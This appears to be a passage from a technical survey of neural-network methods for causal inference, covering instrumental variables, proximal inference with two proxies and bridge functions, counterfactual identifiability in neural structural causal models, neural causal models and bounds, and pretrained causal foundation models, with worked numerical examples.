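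Hartford and colleagues also applied Deep IV to over 20 million observations from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, to estimate how an advertisement's position affects clicks. Naive regression estimated that moving from first to second place cuts the click rate by 70%, while Deep IV estimated 12%. The true figure is unknown, but Deep IV's estimates reproduced the broad findings of an earlier study that required much more manual work, including that position matters more to little-known websites when people search for their brand. The instruments were unusually good because Bing had randomly assigned advertisements to different ranking algorithms.

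Kompa, Kolokotrones and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning Methods for Proximal Inference via Maximum Moment Restriction*, sort later methods into those with two stages and those with one. The newer two-stage methods write f as a weighted sum of features that a network learns. The first stage then has to predict only the average of each feature, not the whole distribution of the treatment. One-stage methods use the fact that if the errors average zero at every value of Z, then for every function g,

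E[(Y − f(T, X)) · g(Z, X)] = 0

Some of these estimators train a second network to find the function g that exposes the largest remaining pattern in the errors, and train the first network to remove that pattern.

### Two proxies with different roles

Good instruments are rare, and proxies are more common. To recover an effect from a single proxy, Vollmer and colleagues had to know how often it was wrong. Kuroki and Pearl (2014), in *Measurement bias and effect restoration in causal inference*, derived conditions under which an analyst can recover effects from proxies with or without an external study of the error rate. With two proxies, the analyst can sometimes estimate the error rate from the records alone. Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*, then showed that the analyst doesn't need the error rate.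 Their approach grew into the field of proximal causal inference.

The treatment-side proxy, Z, may influence the treatment but must not affect the outcome in any other way. The outcome-side proxy, W, may influence the outcome, but neither the treatment nor Z may affect it. Both must reflect the hidden confounder, and no other unmeasured variable may connect them.

*Identifying Interventional Joint Distributions via Extended Bridge Functions* (Schott, 2026) illustrates this with flu vaccination and hospital stays for respiratory disease. People who take care of their health are more likely to get vaccinated and may also be less likely to end up in hospital, but how well people take care of their health is hard to measure. Cancer screening can serve as Z, since it doesn't prevent respiratory infections. Traumatic injuries can serve as W. A flu vaccine doesn't prevent them, so if vaccinated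 people have fewer injuries, the gap is evidence of how vaccinated and unvaccinated people differ. Epidemiologists call such variables negative controls.

### Solving the postcode example

In the postcode example, drug A works only for poorer patients but mostly affluent ones take it, and adjusting for postcode, which matches wealth 90% of the time, gave a success rate of 0.36 instead of the true 0.50. Let postcode be W, and add a second proxy, Z, for whether the patient has private insurance. Suppose insurance matches wealth 80% of the time and, among equally wealthy patients, has no connection with postcode, drug or outcome. These are the expected numbers among 1,000 patients on A:

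| Insurance | Patients | In poor postcodes | In affluent postcodes | Did well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 320 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Private | 680 | 100 | 580 | 40 |

The bridge function gives every patient on A a score that depends on her postcode, a in poor postcodes and b in affluent ones. In each insurance group, the scores must add up to the number of patients who did well:

160a + 160b = 160

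100a + 580b = 40

The solution is a = 1.125 and b = −0.125. Half of all patients live in each kind of postcode, so the estimated success rate if everyone took A is (1.125 − 0.125)/2 = 0.50, which is correct.

Neither score is a probability, and 1.125 is a poor prediction for patients on A in poor postcodes, of whom about 69% did well. What matters is the average score at each level of wealth:

Poorer patients: 0.9 × 1.125 + 0.1 × (−0.125) = 1

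Affluent patients: 0.1 × 1.125 + 0.9 × (−0.125) = 0

These are A's true success rates in the two groups. The scores must be further apart than these rates because 10% of patients live in the "wrong" kind of postcode, which pulls the two averages together.

The analyst never sees wealth, but she can find these scores using the second proxy, insurance. In each insurance group, the number of patients who did well and the number in each kind of postcode depend only on how many poor and affluent patients the group contains. Because the two groups contain different mixes, scores that match the outcomes in both must also match them for poor and affluent patients separately. With postcode alone, she would have one equation and two unknowns.

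Miao and colleagues write the whole calculation as a product of matrices:

P(y | do(t)) = P(y | Z, t) · P(W | Z, t)⁻¹ · P(W)

The first two factors give the bridge scores, and the third averages them over everyone's postcode. This is equivalent to weighting the insurance groups so that their combined mix of postcodes matches the population's. Usually both groups get some weight, but here the uninsured patients on A already match the population, with half in poor postcodes and half in affluent ones. They therefore get all the weight, and the answer is their success rate, 160 out of 320.

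For continuous variables, the sums become an integral:

E[Y | T, Z, X] = ∫ h(T, w, X) · p(w | T, Z, X) dw

This is the Deep IV equation with W in place of the treatment, and it has the same instability. Once h is known, the average outcome under treatment t is the average of h(t, W, X) over the population.

Completeness is harder to defend here because it now concerns the hidden confounder. If wealth had three levels that mattered, two kinds of postcode and two insurance groups would not be enough. An analyst can check that postcode and insurance are related among patients on the same drug, but she can't learn from the records how many levels of wealth matter. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proximal Learning for Trials With External Controls* that, for a continuous confounder U, the proxies have to predict U, U², U³ and every other variation in U.

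When Z has too few categories to estimate an effect, Miao and colleagues' method can sometimes still test whether there is one. For example, with three levels of wealth, three kinds of postcode and insurance recorded as yes or no, an analyst could test whether choosing A over B makes any difference at any level of wealth.

### A neural network for the bridge function

Kompa and colleagues train a network to represent h in a single stage. Their method is called neural maximum moment restriction (NMMR). Let rᵢ = yᵢ − h(tᵢ, wᵢ, xᵢ) be the network's error on patient i. Apart from a penalty on large weights, the loss is

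(1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ rᵢ · rⱼ · kᵢⱼ

The number kᵢⱼ is close to 1 when patients i and j have similar treatments, features and values of Z, and close to 0 when they don't. If two similar patients have errors of +1 and +1, their four terms add up to about 4. If the errors are +1 and −1, the terms cancel. The loss therefore allows individual errors but penalises errors that mostly have the same sign among similar patients, because the bridge equation requires errors to average zero among such patients. Similarity doesn't depend on W, so the errors may mostly have one sign in poor postcodes and the opposite sign in affluent ones, as in the worked example.

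This version, NMMR-V, includes the terms that pair each patient with herself. These terms bias the estimate of the loss, so a second version, NMMR-U, leaves them out. Kompa and colleagues prove that the estimated bridge approaches the true one as the sample grows, provided training succeeds, the network grows at a suitable rate, and a further completeness condition makes the bridge unique.

They tested the method on two synthetic benchmarks. The first adapts the airline simulation. Demand for travel is the hidden confounder, the cost of fuel is Z, and the number of visits to a booking website is W. Fuel cost can serve as a treatment-side proxy as well as an instrument because it carries information about demand once the fare is known. A high fare when fuel is cheap suggests that many people wanted to fly. NMMR-U had the lowest error at every sample size from 1,000 to 50,000, with NMMR-V close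 behind. Two kernel methods could not handle 50,000 examples, and an earlier two-stage neural method had trouble from 10,000 upwards. However, ordinary linear regression also gave relatively unbiased estimates, so this benchmark is not a very demanding test of whether a method removes confounding.

In the second benchmark, the treatment and W are both 4,096-pixel images of a heart, and the hidden confounder sets the heart's vertical position in the treatment image. One of the two NMMR versions had the lowest error at every sample size. A network with the same architecture, trained to predict the outcome in the ordinary way, came second to last. Because this architecture did much better with the bridge loss, the benchmark is stronger evidence for the method than the airline result.

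### Weak and invalid proxies

The postcode example also shows that a weak proxy makes the estimate more sensitive to chance. Suppose insurance matches wealth only 55% of the time. The expected numbers still give scores of 1.125 and −0.125, but the two insurance groups contain similar mixes of patients, so the two equations are nearly the same. If by chance five more uninsured patients and five fewer insured ones did well, the estimated success rate would rise from 0.50 to 0.59. With the original proxy, the same change would raise it to only 0.52. If insurance had no connection with wealth, the equations would be identical and would not determine the estimate.

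More data helps with a weak proxy but not with an invalid one. Suppose private insurance also pays for a dietician, who brings blood sugar under control for a quarter of the insured affluent patients on A, even though the drug does nothing for them. Insurance now affects the outcome directly, so it is no longer a valid proxy. The true success rate if everyone took A is 0.60, but the bridge equations still give 0.50. Adjusting for postcode alone gives 0.49, so adding insurance as a second proxy barely improves the estimate.

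Giving valid proxies the wrong roles can do similar damage. *Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding* (Jung, 2026) tested methods that need assigned proxy roles on three semi-synthetic datasets. The methods were accurate with the correct roles but much less so with the wrong ones.

Several methods are designed to tolerate some invalid proxies. *Adaptive Proximal Causal Inference with Some Invalid Proxies* (2025) takes a median over the candidates, which works when more than half are valid. *Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies* (2025) requires valid outcome-side proxies but only a lower bound on the number of valid treatment-side proxies, and it does not identify which of them are valid. An analyst still has to justify these counts from outside knowledge.

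When the median method was applied to intensive care, its estimates varied with the choice of proxy. The treatment was right heart catheterisation, in which doctors pass a thin tube into the heart to take measurements. Across ten choices of proxy, the estimated effect on survival over 30 days ranged from −1.81 to −1.31. All ten confidence intervals excluded zero, so every choice supported the conclusion that the procedure was harmful, though the proxies could still share a flaw.

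### Learning the proxies from data

Choosing proxies by hand is difficult when a dataset has hundreds of variables. *Automating the Selection of Proxy Variables of Unmeasured Confounders* (2024) is one of several attempts to find them automatically. In *Proximal Causal Learning under Unmeasured Confounding*, Tang and Wang (2026) instead use networks to construct proxies from ordinary features. Their method, PCL-U, trains one network to produce a Z related to the treatment but not the outcome, another to produce a W related to the outcome but not the treatment, and a third to capture features related to both. It then estimates the bridge with NMMR-V.

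The training objective differs from the real requirement, which is that Z be unrelated to the outcome among people with the same treatment, features and hidden confounder. Across all people, a valid Z is usually related to the outcome, because the confounder affects both. Nobody can check the requirement without seeing the confounder, and Tang and Wang acknowledge that the data can't show whether the learned proxies are valid.

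On IHDP, PCL-U had a PEHE of 0.46, compared with 0.57 for the next best method, but IHDP has no hidden confounder. Their synthetic data are more relevant. Each dataset contains valid proxies with four dimensions each, scrambled together so that PCL-U has to separate them. NMMR receives proxies specified in advance, and CBRE is a balancing method that assumes there is no hidden confounding. These are the errors in the average effect:

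| Hidden confounder | CBRE | NMMR | PCL-U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dimension | 0.030 | 0.029 | 0.036 |
| 2 dimensions | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.037 |
| 2 dimensions, twice as strong | 0.195 | 0.128 | 0.084 |
| 8 dimensions | 0.249 | 0.272 | 0.210 |

The proxy methods clearly help when confounding is strong. In the other rows CBRE does about as well, probably because twelve fairly accurate measurements of the confounder leave little bias to remove. All three methods do badly when the confounder has more dimensions than each proxy, as expected from the completeness condition. Since valid proxies were always present, the experiment can't show how PCL-U would perform on records without them.

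Jung's own method, PROBE, doesn't require assigning roles to the proxies or solving an inverse problem. It holds out one block of the proxies, such as one quarter of a chest X-ray, and trains a network to summarise the rest so that, given the summary, the held-out block no longer helps to predict who received the treatment. If the block is informative enough about the confounder and is related to the treatment only through the confounder, adjusting for the summary gives the right average effect. If it isn't known which blocks meet these conditions, PROBE tries many ways of dividing the proxies, discards those where the held-out block still helps to predict treatment, and takes the estimate shared by the largest group of the remaining divisions. It fails if the invalid divisions agree on a wrong answer and outnumber the rest.

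In one test with real X-rays and simulated treatments, the treatment left a mark on the central strip of the image, and the true effect was 1. PROBE excluded that strip in all 50 datasets and had an average error of 0.14. A network that adjusted for the whole image had an error of 0.27.

However, balance is a demanding requirement. In the postcode example, half of the uninsured patients on A are poor, compared with 94% of those on B. Postcode and insurance would therefore each still predict the drug after adjustment for the other. No division would pass an exact balance check, even though the bridge equations solve the problem easily. PROBE is better suited to rich proxies that together capture nearly everything that influences the choice of treatment.

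Other researchers have extended what bridge functions can estimate. Schott's version recovers the joint distribution of the outcome and both proxies under a treatment, which is generally more than the standard version recovers. *Proximal Inference for Indirect and Intervening Effects in Population Interventions* (Bai, Cui and Sun, 2025) estimates effects that pass through an intermediate variable, such as alcohol's effect on depression through feelings of detachment from oneself. *ProximalFM* (2026) tests an approach that does much of the learning in advance, on generated datasets whose proxies range from almost useless to almost perfect.

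### Comparisons with randomised trials

Song and colleagues used proxies to make up for the lack of a placebo group in HPTN 083, an HIV-prevention trial. The trial randomly assigned about 4,600 people to either cabotegravir injections or a daily pill. After one year, 0.41% of the cabotegravir group and 1.22% of the pill group had become infected. A placebo group would have been hard to justify because it meant withholding effective prevention, but without one the trial couldn't show how many infections each drug had prevented.

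Another trial had a placebo group, in which 2.98% became infected, but its participants came from different places and may have faced different local risks. The "treatment" is which trial a person joined, and the hidden confounder is the local risk of HIV transmission. Song and colleagues used region (Latin America or elsewhere) as Z and infection with gonorrhoea or chlamydia at the start as W. Both proxies have only two values, so the bridge analysis assumes that dividing local risk into high and low is enough. A second analysis allows a continuous risk but assumes particular regression formulas.

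They concluded that cabotegravir works better than placebo would have in the same people. This conclusion is fairly easy to reach because the infection rate in the other trial's placebo group was already seven times the rate on cabotegravir. But nobody can check the estimated placebo rate, because every group in HPTN 083 received an active drug. Researchers could test the method on a trial with a placebo group by hiding that group, estimating its infection rate from another trial, and comparing the estimate with the actual rate.

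Tang and Wang's results on Jobs are closer to a direct check, because that benchmark adds an observational comparison group to a randomised trial of job training. PCL-U's error in estimating the effect on people who received the training was 0.077, compared with 0.064 for counterfactual regression with the MMD penalty, which assumes that the records contain every confounder. The gap is smaller than the variation between runs, so the learned proxies did not visibly improve the estimate on this dataset.

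## Neural structural causal models for counterfactual questions

The estimators so far predict average outcomes, for everyone or for patients with the same features. Counterfactual questions concern one person whose outcome is already known. For example, if a woman took drug A and her blood sugar is now 155, what would it have been on drug B? Answering this requires a structural causal model (SCM), and since 2020 several groups have tried to learn one with neural networks.

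Suppose for the moment that we know the equation for blood sugar:

Y = 150 − 10T + U

T is 1 for drug A and 0 for drug B. The noise U stands for everything else about the patient and averages zero. The calculation has three steps:

1. Abduction: on drug A, 155 = 150 − 10 + U, so her noise is U = 15.
2. Action: set T = 0.
3. Prediction: with U still 15, she would have had 150 + 15 = 165 on drug B.

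The answer to the interventional question is 150, the average for patients on B. Her counterfactual value is higher because her result on A shows that her blood sugar runs high. In models where several values of U could have produced the same result, abduction gives a probability distribution over U, so the counterfactual answer is also a distribution.

### Two models that no experiment can separate

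Nobody hands the analyst the equation, and even a perfect trial may not reveal it, as with the two drugs that each cure half their patients. To put that case into equations, let U be a fair coin, let a separate coin decide who gets the treatment, and compare two models:

| | Model 1: Y = U | Model 2: Y = T XOR U |
|---|---|---|
| Share with Y = 1 if everyone is treated | 50% | 50% |
| Share with Y = 1 if no one is treated | 50% | 50% |
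| An untreated unit has Y = 1. Its noise is | U = 1 | U = 1 |
| Under treatment it would have had | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |

In model 1 the treatment has no effect on anyone, and in model 2 it reverses everyone's outcome. Every experiment on T gives the same result in both models, but they imply opposite answers about the untreated unit, each with probability 1. A neural network trained on such data could learn either model with the same accuracy on held-out data.

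### Deep structural causal models

*Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker, 2020) describes how to do all three steps with neural networks. The analyst supplies the causal graph and trains one network per variable to generate that variable from its direct causes and its own noise. The method assumes that the graph is right, that there is no hidden confounding and that the records contain every variable in the graph.

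Abduction is the hard step, because it means running a network backwards, from data to noise. For simple variables Pawlowski and colleagues use normalising flows. A flow turns noise into data through a chain of invertible transformations, so reversing the chain recovers the noise exactly. Flows become expensive for images, because every step has to work on the full set of pixels. For images they use a variational autoencoder, the kind of network behind CEVAE, and split the noise in two. An encoder infers a short code z for the overall shape, and a remainder for each pixel holds whatever the decoder missed. With the settings in their experiments, the counterfactual image is

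new image = old image + μ(z, new causes) − μ(z, old causes)

where μ is the image the decoder predicts. The fine detail of the original carries over, and the decoder supplies only the change.

They tested this on handwritten digits that they had altered so that thicker strokes were also brighter. Thickness affects brightness, and both affect the image. Because they had written the rules themselves, they could draw the true counterfactual for any digit. The test asked what each digit would have looked like with its stroke thickness increased by 2:

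| Model | Average pixel error |
|---|---|
| Image unrelated to thickness and brightness | 41.6 |
| Both affect the image, but thickness doesn't affect brightness | 31.8 |
| Full causal graph | 17.6 |

The model without any links returned the digit unchanged. The middle model, with only some of the links, thickened the strokes but did not change the brightness. The full model was the best of the three, but choosing a model by its fit to the data would not have selected it. Its lower bound on the log-likelihood was −5,693, worse than the middle model's −5,527.

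Pawlowski and colleagues' other test used brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, with a graph linking age, sex, brain volume and the volume of the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled cavities. When they raised a person's age in the model, the ventricles grew slightly and the brain shrank, while the folds of the cortex stayed recognisable. These changes look plausible, but there is no true counterfactual to compare them with. They suggest that a second scan of the same person some years later could serve as an approximate check on counterfactuals about age. They also concede that with such flexible networks, "counterfactuals may not be uniquely defined".

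### Equal fit, different counterfactuals

*Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs* (Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman, 2023) shows that neural structural causal models can give wrong counterfactuals even with the correct graph, no hidden confounding and unlimited data. In one example, U is uniform between 0 and 1, and treated units have Y = U. For untreated units, one model has Y = U − 1 and another has Y = −U. Untreated outcomes are uniform between −1 and 0 in both models, so the data cannot distinguish them, even though they give different counterfactuals.

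The two equations give different counterfactuals for an untreated unit with Y = −0.2, which is near the top of the range for untreated units. Under the first equation, the unit's noise is 0.8, so its outcome under treatment would have been 0.8, near the top of the range for treated units. Under the second, its noise is 0.2 and its outcome under treatment would also have been 0.2, near the bottom of that range.

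The problem is worse when the noise has several dimensions. Suppose the noise is a point in the plane whose coordinates are independent standard normal variables, and the outcome equals that point. A second model could rotate the point by 90 degrees for treated units only. Rotation doesn't change the distribution, so both models fit the data equally well. But an untreated unit at (2, 0) would stay at (2, 0) under treatment in the first model and move to (0, 2) in the second. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman use this construction to prove that fitting the data can't determine counterfactuals for general mechanisms with multi-dimensional noise. Images are the obvious example of outcomes with such noise, and they were the main attraction of deep SCMs.

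They suggest measuring how bad the ambiguity is in practice. After training a network in the usual way, the analyst trains a second one to fit the data equally well but disagree as much as possible with the first network's counterfactuals. The disagreement between the two networks estimates the worst-case error. On the thickness and brightness equation from the digits test, where the answer is identifiable, the fit began to worsen as soon as the researchers pushed for disagreement. On a two-dimensional example that they built to be ambiguous, the networks could disagree by about 1 before the fit suffered. They had scaled the outcomes so that simply repeating the observed outcome as the counterfactual would give an average squared error of about 1, which means that the trained network was no better than that in the worst case.

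### Keeping ranks

The digits equation is identifiable because brightness has one-dimensional noise and always rises with it. Under that condition, units keep their rank when the treatment changes. If 155 is the 80th percentile of blood sugar on drug A, the woman's counterfactual on B is the 80th percentile on B:

y′ = F_B⁻¹(F_A(y))

F_A and F_B are the cumulative distributions of the outcome on each drug. If patient features are confounders, each distribution is taken over patients with the same features. The analyst needs only the patient's rank, not the true value of the noise. Of the two equations above, only Y = U − 1 satisfies the assumption, because Y = −U reverses the ranks.

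Both models fit the data, so the data can't confirm the assumption, and justifying it requires a reason from outside the data. A drug that works through a pathway some patients lack could easily change the patients' order, and in the coin example model 2 reverses the order completely.

Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023), in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, found a setting where outcomes keep their rank for a physical reason. A video player picks a quality level for every few seconds of video, and engineers want to know what download speed the same session would have had at another level. The hidden noise is the capacity of the slowest link in the network. More capacity means a faster download at any quality level, so the ranking of sessions by speed is the same at every level.

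The true answers came from a simulator. When the player had chosen quality levels at random, the squared error was 4.1% of the error of a standard simulator, which assumes that the quality level has no effect on speed. With ordinary choices, it was 10.0% using the randomly assigned algorithm for choosing levels as an instrument and 10.4% using the measured confounder, although the last figure varied a lot between runs.

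Their theorems cover these three situations. The versions for unconfounded data and for instruments require one-dimensional noise and preserved ranks, and the instrument again needs at least as many values as the treatment. With a measured confounder, the noise may have several dimensions and the mechanism only has to be bijective: for each treatment, every value of the noise gives a different outcome, and every outcome comes from some value of the noise. The confounder helps by changing the distribution of the noise. For example, a rotation of the noise that leaves its distribution unchanged among young patients will generally change it among old ones, if the two groups' noise distributions differ enough.

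In a test of this, each unit was an ellipse, and the data showed only one point on it, at one angle. The counterfactual question was where the point would lie at every other angle, so a correct model would draw the whole ellipse. The method's average error was 1% when it used the measured confounder, compared with about 6,600% for ordinary generative networks that ignored the causal structure. Randomising the angle would be ideal for estimating an average effect, but the method then had no confounder to work from, and its error was 607%.

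### Ranks for images

De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, replaced rank with a criterion that works in many dimensions. Of the many maps that turn a noise distribution into a given outcome distribution, they choose the one that moves points the least, measured by total squared distance. This excludes needless rotations, which would add to the distance. Under regularity conditions, exactly one such map exists for each treatment. On the ellipses with random angles, their method had an error of 0.76%, compared with 607% for the earlier method.

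This requires assuming that the real mechanism also moves points by the shortest route, starting from the right noise distribution. The paper's theorem assumes the noise is uniform on a cube. The paper also shows that one noise distribution can always be converted into another, but in several dimensions the converted map generally no longer takes the shortest route. Two analysts who start from different noise distributions can therefore fit the same data perfectly and still reach different counterfactuals for the same patient.

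De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues also applied the method to chest X-rays, where they could only use a classifier to check whether altered images had the intended characteristics. After they changed the patient's recorded race, the classifier's score for recognising race differed by 0.05 percentage points from its score on real images, compared with 8.6 points for an earlier method. For age, the new method did slightly worse. This test can show that an image resembles the requested group, but not that this patient's scan would have looked that way, and the researchers warn against reading it as evidence of causal validity.

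### When two models agree on everything

A learned model doesn't have to recover the true noise to give the right counterfactuals. It can measure the noise in other units, much as a thermometer can use Celsius or Fahrenheit. Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, make this precise. They consider two SCMs with the same causal order and look for a one-to-one relabelling h of each noise variable that turns one model's noise distribution into the other's and satisfies

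f₂(v, h(u)) = f₁(v, u)

for all values v of the other variables. If such a relabelling exists, the models are exogenously isomorphic, and Chen and Du prove that they agree on every counterfactual question.

The relabelling h must not depend on v. In the coin example, matching Y = U with Y = T XOR U requires h(u) = u for untreated units and h(u) = 1 − u for treated ones. No single h does both, so the two models can give different counterfactual answers.

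Chen and Du then give conditions under which every model that fits the data is isomorphic to the true one. The analyst must know the causal order, the noise terms must be independent of one another, and the data must have positive density everywhere. Each mechanism must also be triangular and monotonic. Triangular means that when a variable has several components, each one depends on its own noise and that of earlier components. Monotonic means that each component always increases or always decreases as its own noise increases. These conditions allow vector-valued variables, but the analyst must put the components in order, and the pixels of an image have no natural order.

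They tested the conditions on 50 random simulated SCMs by breaking them one at a time. For one type of network, the typical error in the counterfactuals was 0.46 when all the conditions held, 0.53 with dependent noise, 0.67 without the triangular form and 0.79 with the causal order reversed. The margin of error is about 0.05, so the effect of dependent noise is the least certain.

*Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) shows that counterfactuals can be identified without monotonicity. For triangular models with a shared order, it is enough that the mechanisms are invertible and that the map between the two models' noise is the same in every context. The second requirement is the earlier condition on h, so an analyst who does not assume monotonicity needs another reason to believe it holds.

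### Neural causal models

All these results depend on an assumption about the shape of the mechanisms. Other work assumes only the causal graph, allows hidden confounders, and uses neural networks to find out whether the graph and the data determine the answer to a counterfactual question.

Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Causal-Neural Connection*, introduced neural causal models (NCMs). An NCM has one network per variable, which takes in the variable's direct causes and uniform random noise. Variables with a hidden common cause share a noise input. Xia and colleagues prove that an NCM can exactly represent any SCM whose variables have finitely many values, including its counterfactuals. They also prove that observational data alone still generally can't determine the effects of interventions. An NCM can fit the data and give the wrong effects, so the causal graph has to rule out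 enough of these NCMs.

To see whether it does, they train two copies of the NCM on the same data. Both must fit, but one tries to make the answer to the causal question as large as possible and the other tries to make it as small as possible. For a question whose answer is a probability Q, the losses are

pushing up: −(average log-likelihood of the data) − λ · log Q

pushing down: −(average log-likelihood of the data) − λ · log(1 − Q)

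The weight λ starts high and falls during training, so that fitting the data matters most by the end. If the copies finish with the same value of Q, every model consistent with the graph and the data gives that value, and the analyst can report it. If their values differ, Q isn't identifiable.

In the coin example, both copies would give 50% for the share of units with Y = 1 under treatment, so that quantity is identifiable. But one copy could learn Y = U and the other Y = T XOR U. For an untreated unit with Y = 1, the first would then predict Y = 1 under treatment and the second Y = 0.

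The 2021 method handled interventional questions and observational data. Xia, Pan and Bareinboim (2022), in *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation*, extended it to counterfactual questions and to any mixture of observational and experimental data. They prove that the procedure is sound and complete. It returns an answer exactly when the question is identifiable from the graph and the data supplied, and the answer it returns is correct. The proof requires that:

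- the graph is correct and has no cycles;
- every variable has finitely many values;
- every combination of values has positive probability in the data supplied;
- the data are unlimited, so that the distributions are known exactly;
- training finds the true maximum and minimum.

Experiments can't always reveal that a causal graph is wrong. In one of their examples, a casino guesses which of three slot machines a customer will choose and sets that machine to win 40% of the time, the next machine in the cycle 60%, and the remaining one 20%. Machine 0 wins 40% of the time both for customers who choose it and for customers sent to it at random, so an experiment shows no sign of confounding. Yet a customer who chose machine 2 would have won 60% of the time on machine 0. An analyst whose graph has no hidden link between choice and payout would estimate 40%.

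With finite data the two copies never agree exactly, so the analyst has to set a tolerance. The 2021 experiments used 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05. The 2022 paper tested 32 simulated settings, combining four questions, four graphs, and data with or without an experiment. It compared NCMs trained by maximum likelihood with NCMs trained as generative adversarial networks, in which a second network is trained to distinguish generated samples from real ones. The adversarial version was more accurate on average at classifying questions as identifiable or not. The likelihood version did slightly better on identifiable questions but much worse on the others, which it tended to misclassify as identifiable. On identifiable questions, the adversarial version's error fell below 0.05 with enough data, even when one variable had 16 dimensions.

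Declaring too many answers identifiable is the more dangerous mistake, and poor training would make it more likely. If the copies stop before reaching the true extremes, their answers end up too close together, and the analyst concludes that the answer is identifiable when the optimisation has simply failed.

### Bounds on counterfactuals

When the copies disagree, the truth must still lie between their two answers if training has worked. In the coin example the range runs from 0 to 1, which is uninformative, but it is often much narrower.

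Suppose that in a large randomised trial 90% of patients recover on drug A and 50% on drug B. A patient took B and did not recover. Would she have recovered on A? Out of every 100 patients, 50 would fail to recover on B and 10 on A. If all 10 are among the 50, the other 40 would have recovered on A, so her chance is at least 40/50, or 80%. If none of the 10 are among the 50, her chance is 100%. A range of 80% to 100% may be precise enough for a doctor or a court. If the analyst also assumes that everyone who would recover on B would recover on A, the answer is exactly 80%.

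For larger problems, researchers compute the bounds numerically. *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models* (2026) describes several methods that, like NCMs, train generative networks to match the data while maximising or minimising an effect. A 2024 result showed that one of them, NeuralPartialID, approaches the correct bounds for continuous variables as the amount of data grows, if the mechanisms don't change too abruptly. Like the test for identification, these methods depend on the optimiser finding the largest and smallest effects that fit the data. If it stops short, the interval is too narrow and may exclude the true effect.

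Discrete problems can avoid this. Rossetto and Antonucci (2026), in *Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming*, turn any counterfactual question into a linear programme, whose exact maximum and minimum standard software can find. Their bounds don't require a full causal graph, only the data and a partial order among the variables that the question implies. They prove that the bounds are tight, meaning that each end of the interval is the answer under some SCM consistent with the data and the order. An analyst who trusts a more detailed graph may be able to narrow the interval further.

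Other recent work trains one network in advance to handle many such problems. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) does this to compute bounds for discrete SCMs. *CAFE* (2026) estimates a probability distribution over an individual's counterfactual outcome and proves that, given the causal graph, this distribution narrows to a single value under certain conditions.

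## Networks pretrained on simulated causal problems

With most of the methods covered so far, an analyst trains and tunes a new model for every dataset. In 2025, three research groups released networks that don't need this step. The developers train each network once, on simulated datasets whose true effects they know. An analyst can then give the network her own records and get estimated effects without further training. Stith and colleagues call these networks causal foundation models.

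### Training on simulated datasets

The technique comes from ordinary prediction. In 2022, Samuel Müller and colleagues introduced the prior-data fitted network (PFN), a transformer (the kind of network behind language models) that takes a whole table of data as input. The table holds records with known outcomes, plus a record whose outcome the network must predict. The network's weights stay the same from one table to the next, and it picks up the pattern from the table itself, much as a language model can continue a list of translated words after a few examples. Researchers call this in-context learning. The best-known PFN, TabPFN, was trained only on simulated tables but predicts very well on real ones, as Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do-PFN*.

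For causal questions, training repeats four steps:

1. Draw an SCM at random from a prior, which is a distribution over possible SCMs. The draw settles the graph, the equations, the noise, and which variables serve as the treatment, the outcome and the features.
2. Run the equations to generate an observational dataset, in which simulated patients get their treatments in whatever way the SCM dictates.
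3. Replace the treatment equation with a fixed treatment and run the remaining equations to find the outcomes under that treatment.
4. Give the transformer the observational dataset and a new patient's features, ask for her outcome under a treatment t, and adjust the weights to make the true answer more probable.

The loss for one question is

−log q(true answer | x, t, observational dataset)

where q is the probability distribution that the network outputs. Some ordinary PFNs train on real tables, but step 4 needs the true answer under both treatments, which real records don't contain.

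### How the prior affects the answer

The records in the postcode example could come from a population where wealth is a hidden confounder and drug A would work for 50% of patients, or from one where postcode is the only confounder and drug A would work for 36%.

Suppose a developer's prior contains just these two worlds, in equal numbers. During training, the network receives many datasets with the same pattern, and the correct answer is 0.50 for half of them and 0.36 for the other half. The loss is lowest when the network gives each answer a probability of one half, so its average estimate is 0.43, however many patients the hospital has. If 90% of the simulations had the hidden confounder, the estimate from the same hospital data would be 0.486.

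A prior that includes only the second world gives an estimate of 0.36 with high confidence. The interval around this estimate narrows as records accumulate, even if the hospital did not measure every confounder.

Vahid Balazadeh and colleagues, who developed CausalPFN, proved a general version of this. As Stith and colleagues report it, CausalPFN's estimate of the average outcome under a treatment approaches the true value as the dataset grows if and only if that average is identifiable among the SCMs in the prior. The simulator's code therefore contains the assumptions that an analyst would normally have to state and defend.

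### CausalPFN, Do-PFN and CausalFM

The three networks of 2025 differ most in what their simulators include.

| Network | Causal settings in the prior | What it predicts | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | Measured confounders only | Average outcome under each treatment | About 19 million |
| Do-PFN | A mixture of random graphs, some with hidden confounders | Distribution of outcomes under each treatment | 7.3 million |
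| CausalFM | Measured confounders, front-door or instruments, with a separate network for each | Distribution of the treatment effect | 2.7 million |

In the front-door setting, the treatment works entirely through a measured intermediate variable. For example, a drug might affect blood sugar only through its concentration in the blood. A hidden confounder may influence both the choice of drug and blood sugar, as long as it influences the concentration only through the choice of drug. The analyst can then estimate the drug's effect on the concentration and the concentration's effect on blood sugar, and combine the two.

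These networks are small. Do-PFN took 48 hours to train on a single consumer graphics card. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026) timed one pass through CausalPFN at 0.03 seconds on a data-centre processor, using IHDP with 672 children as context and 75 to predict.

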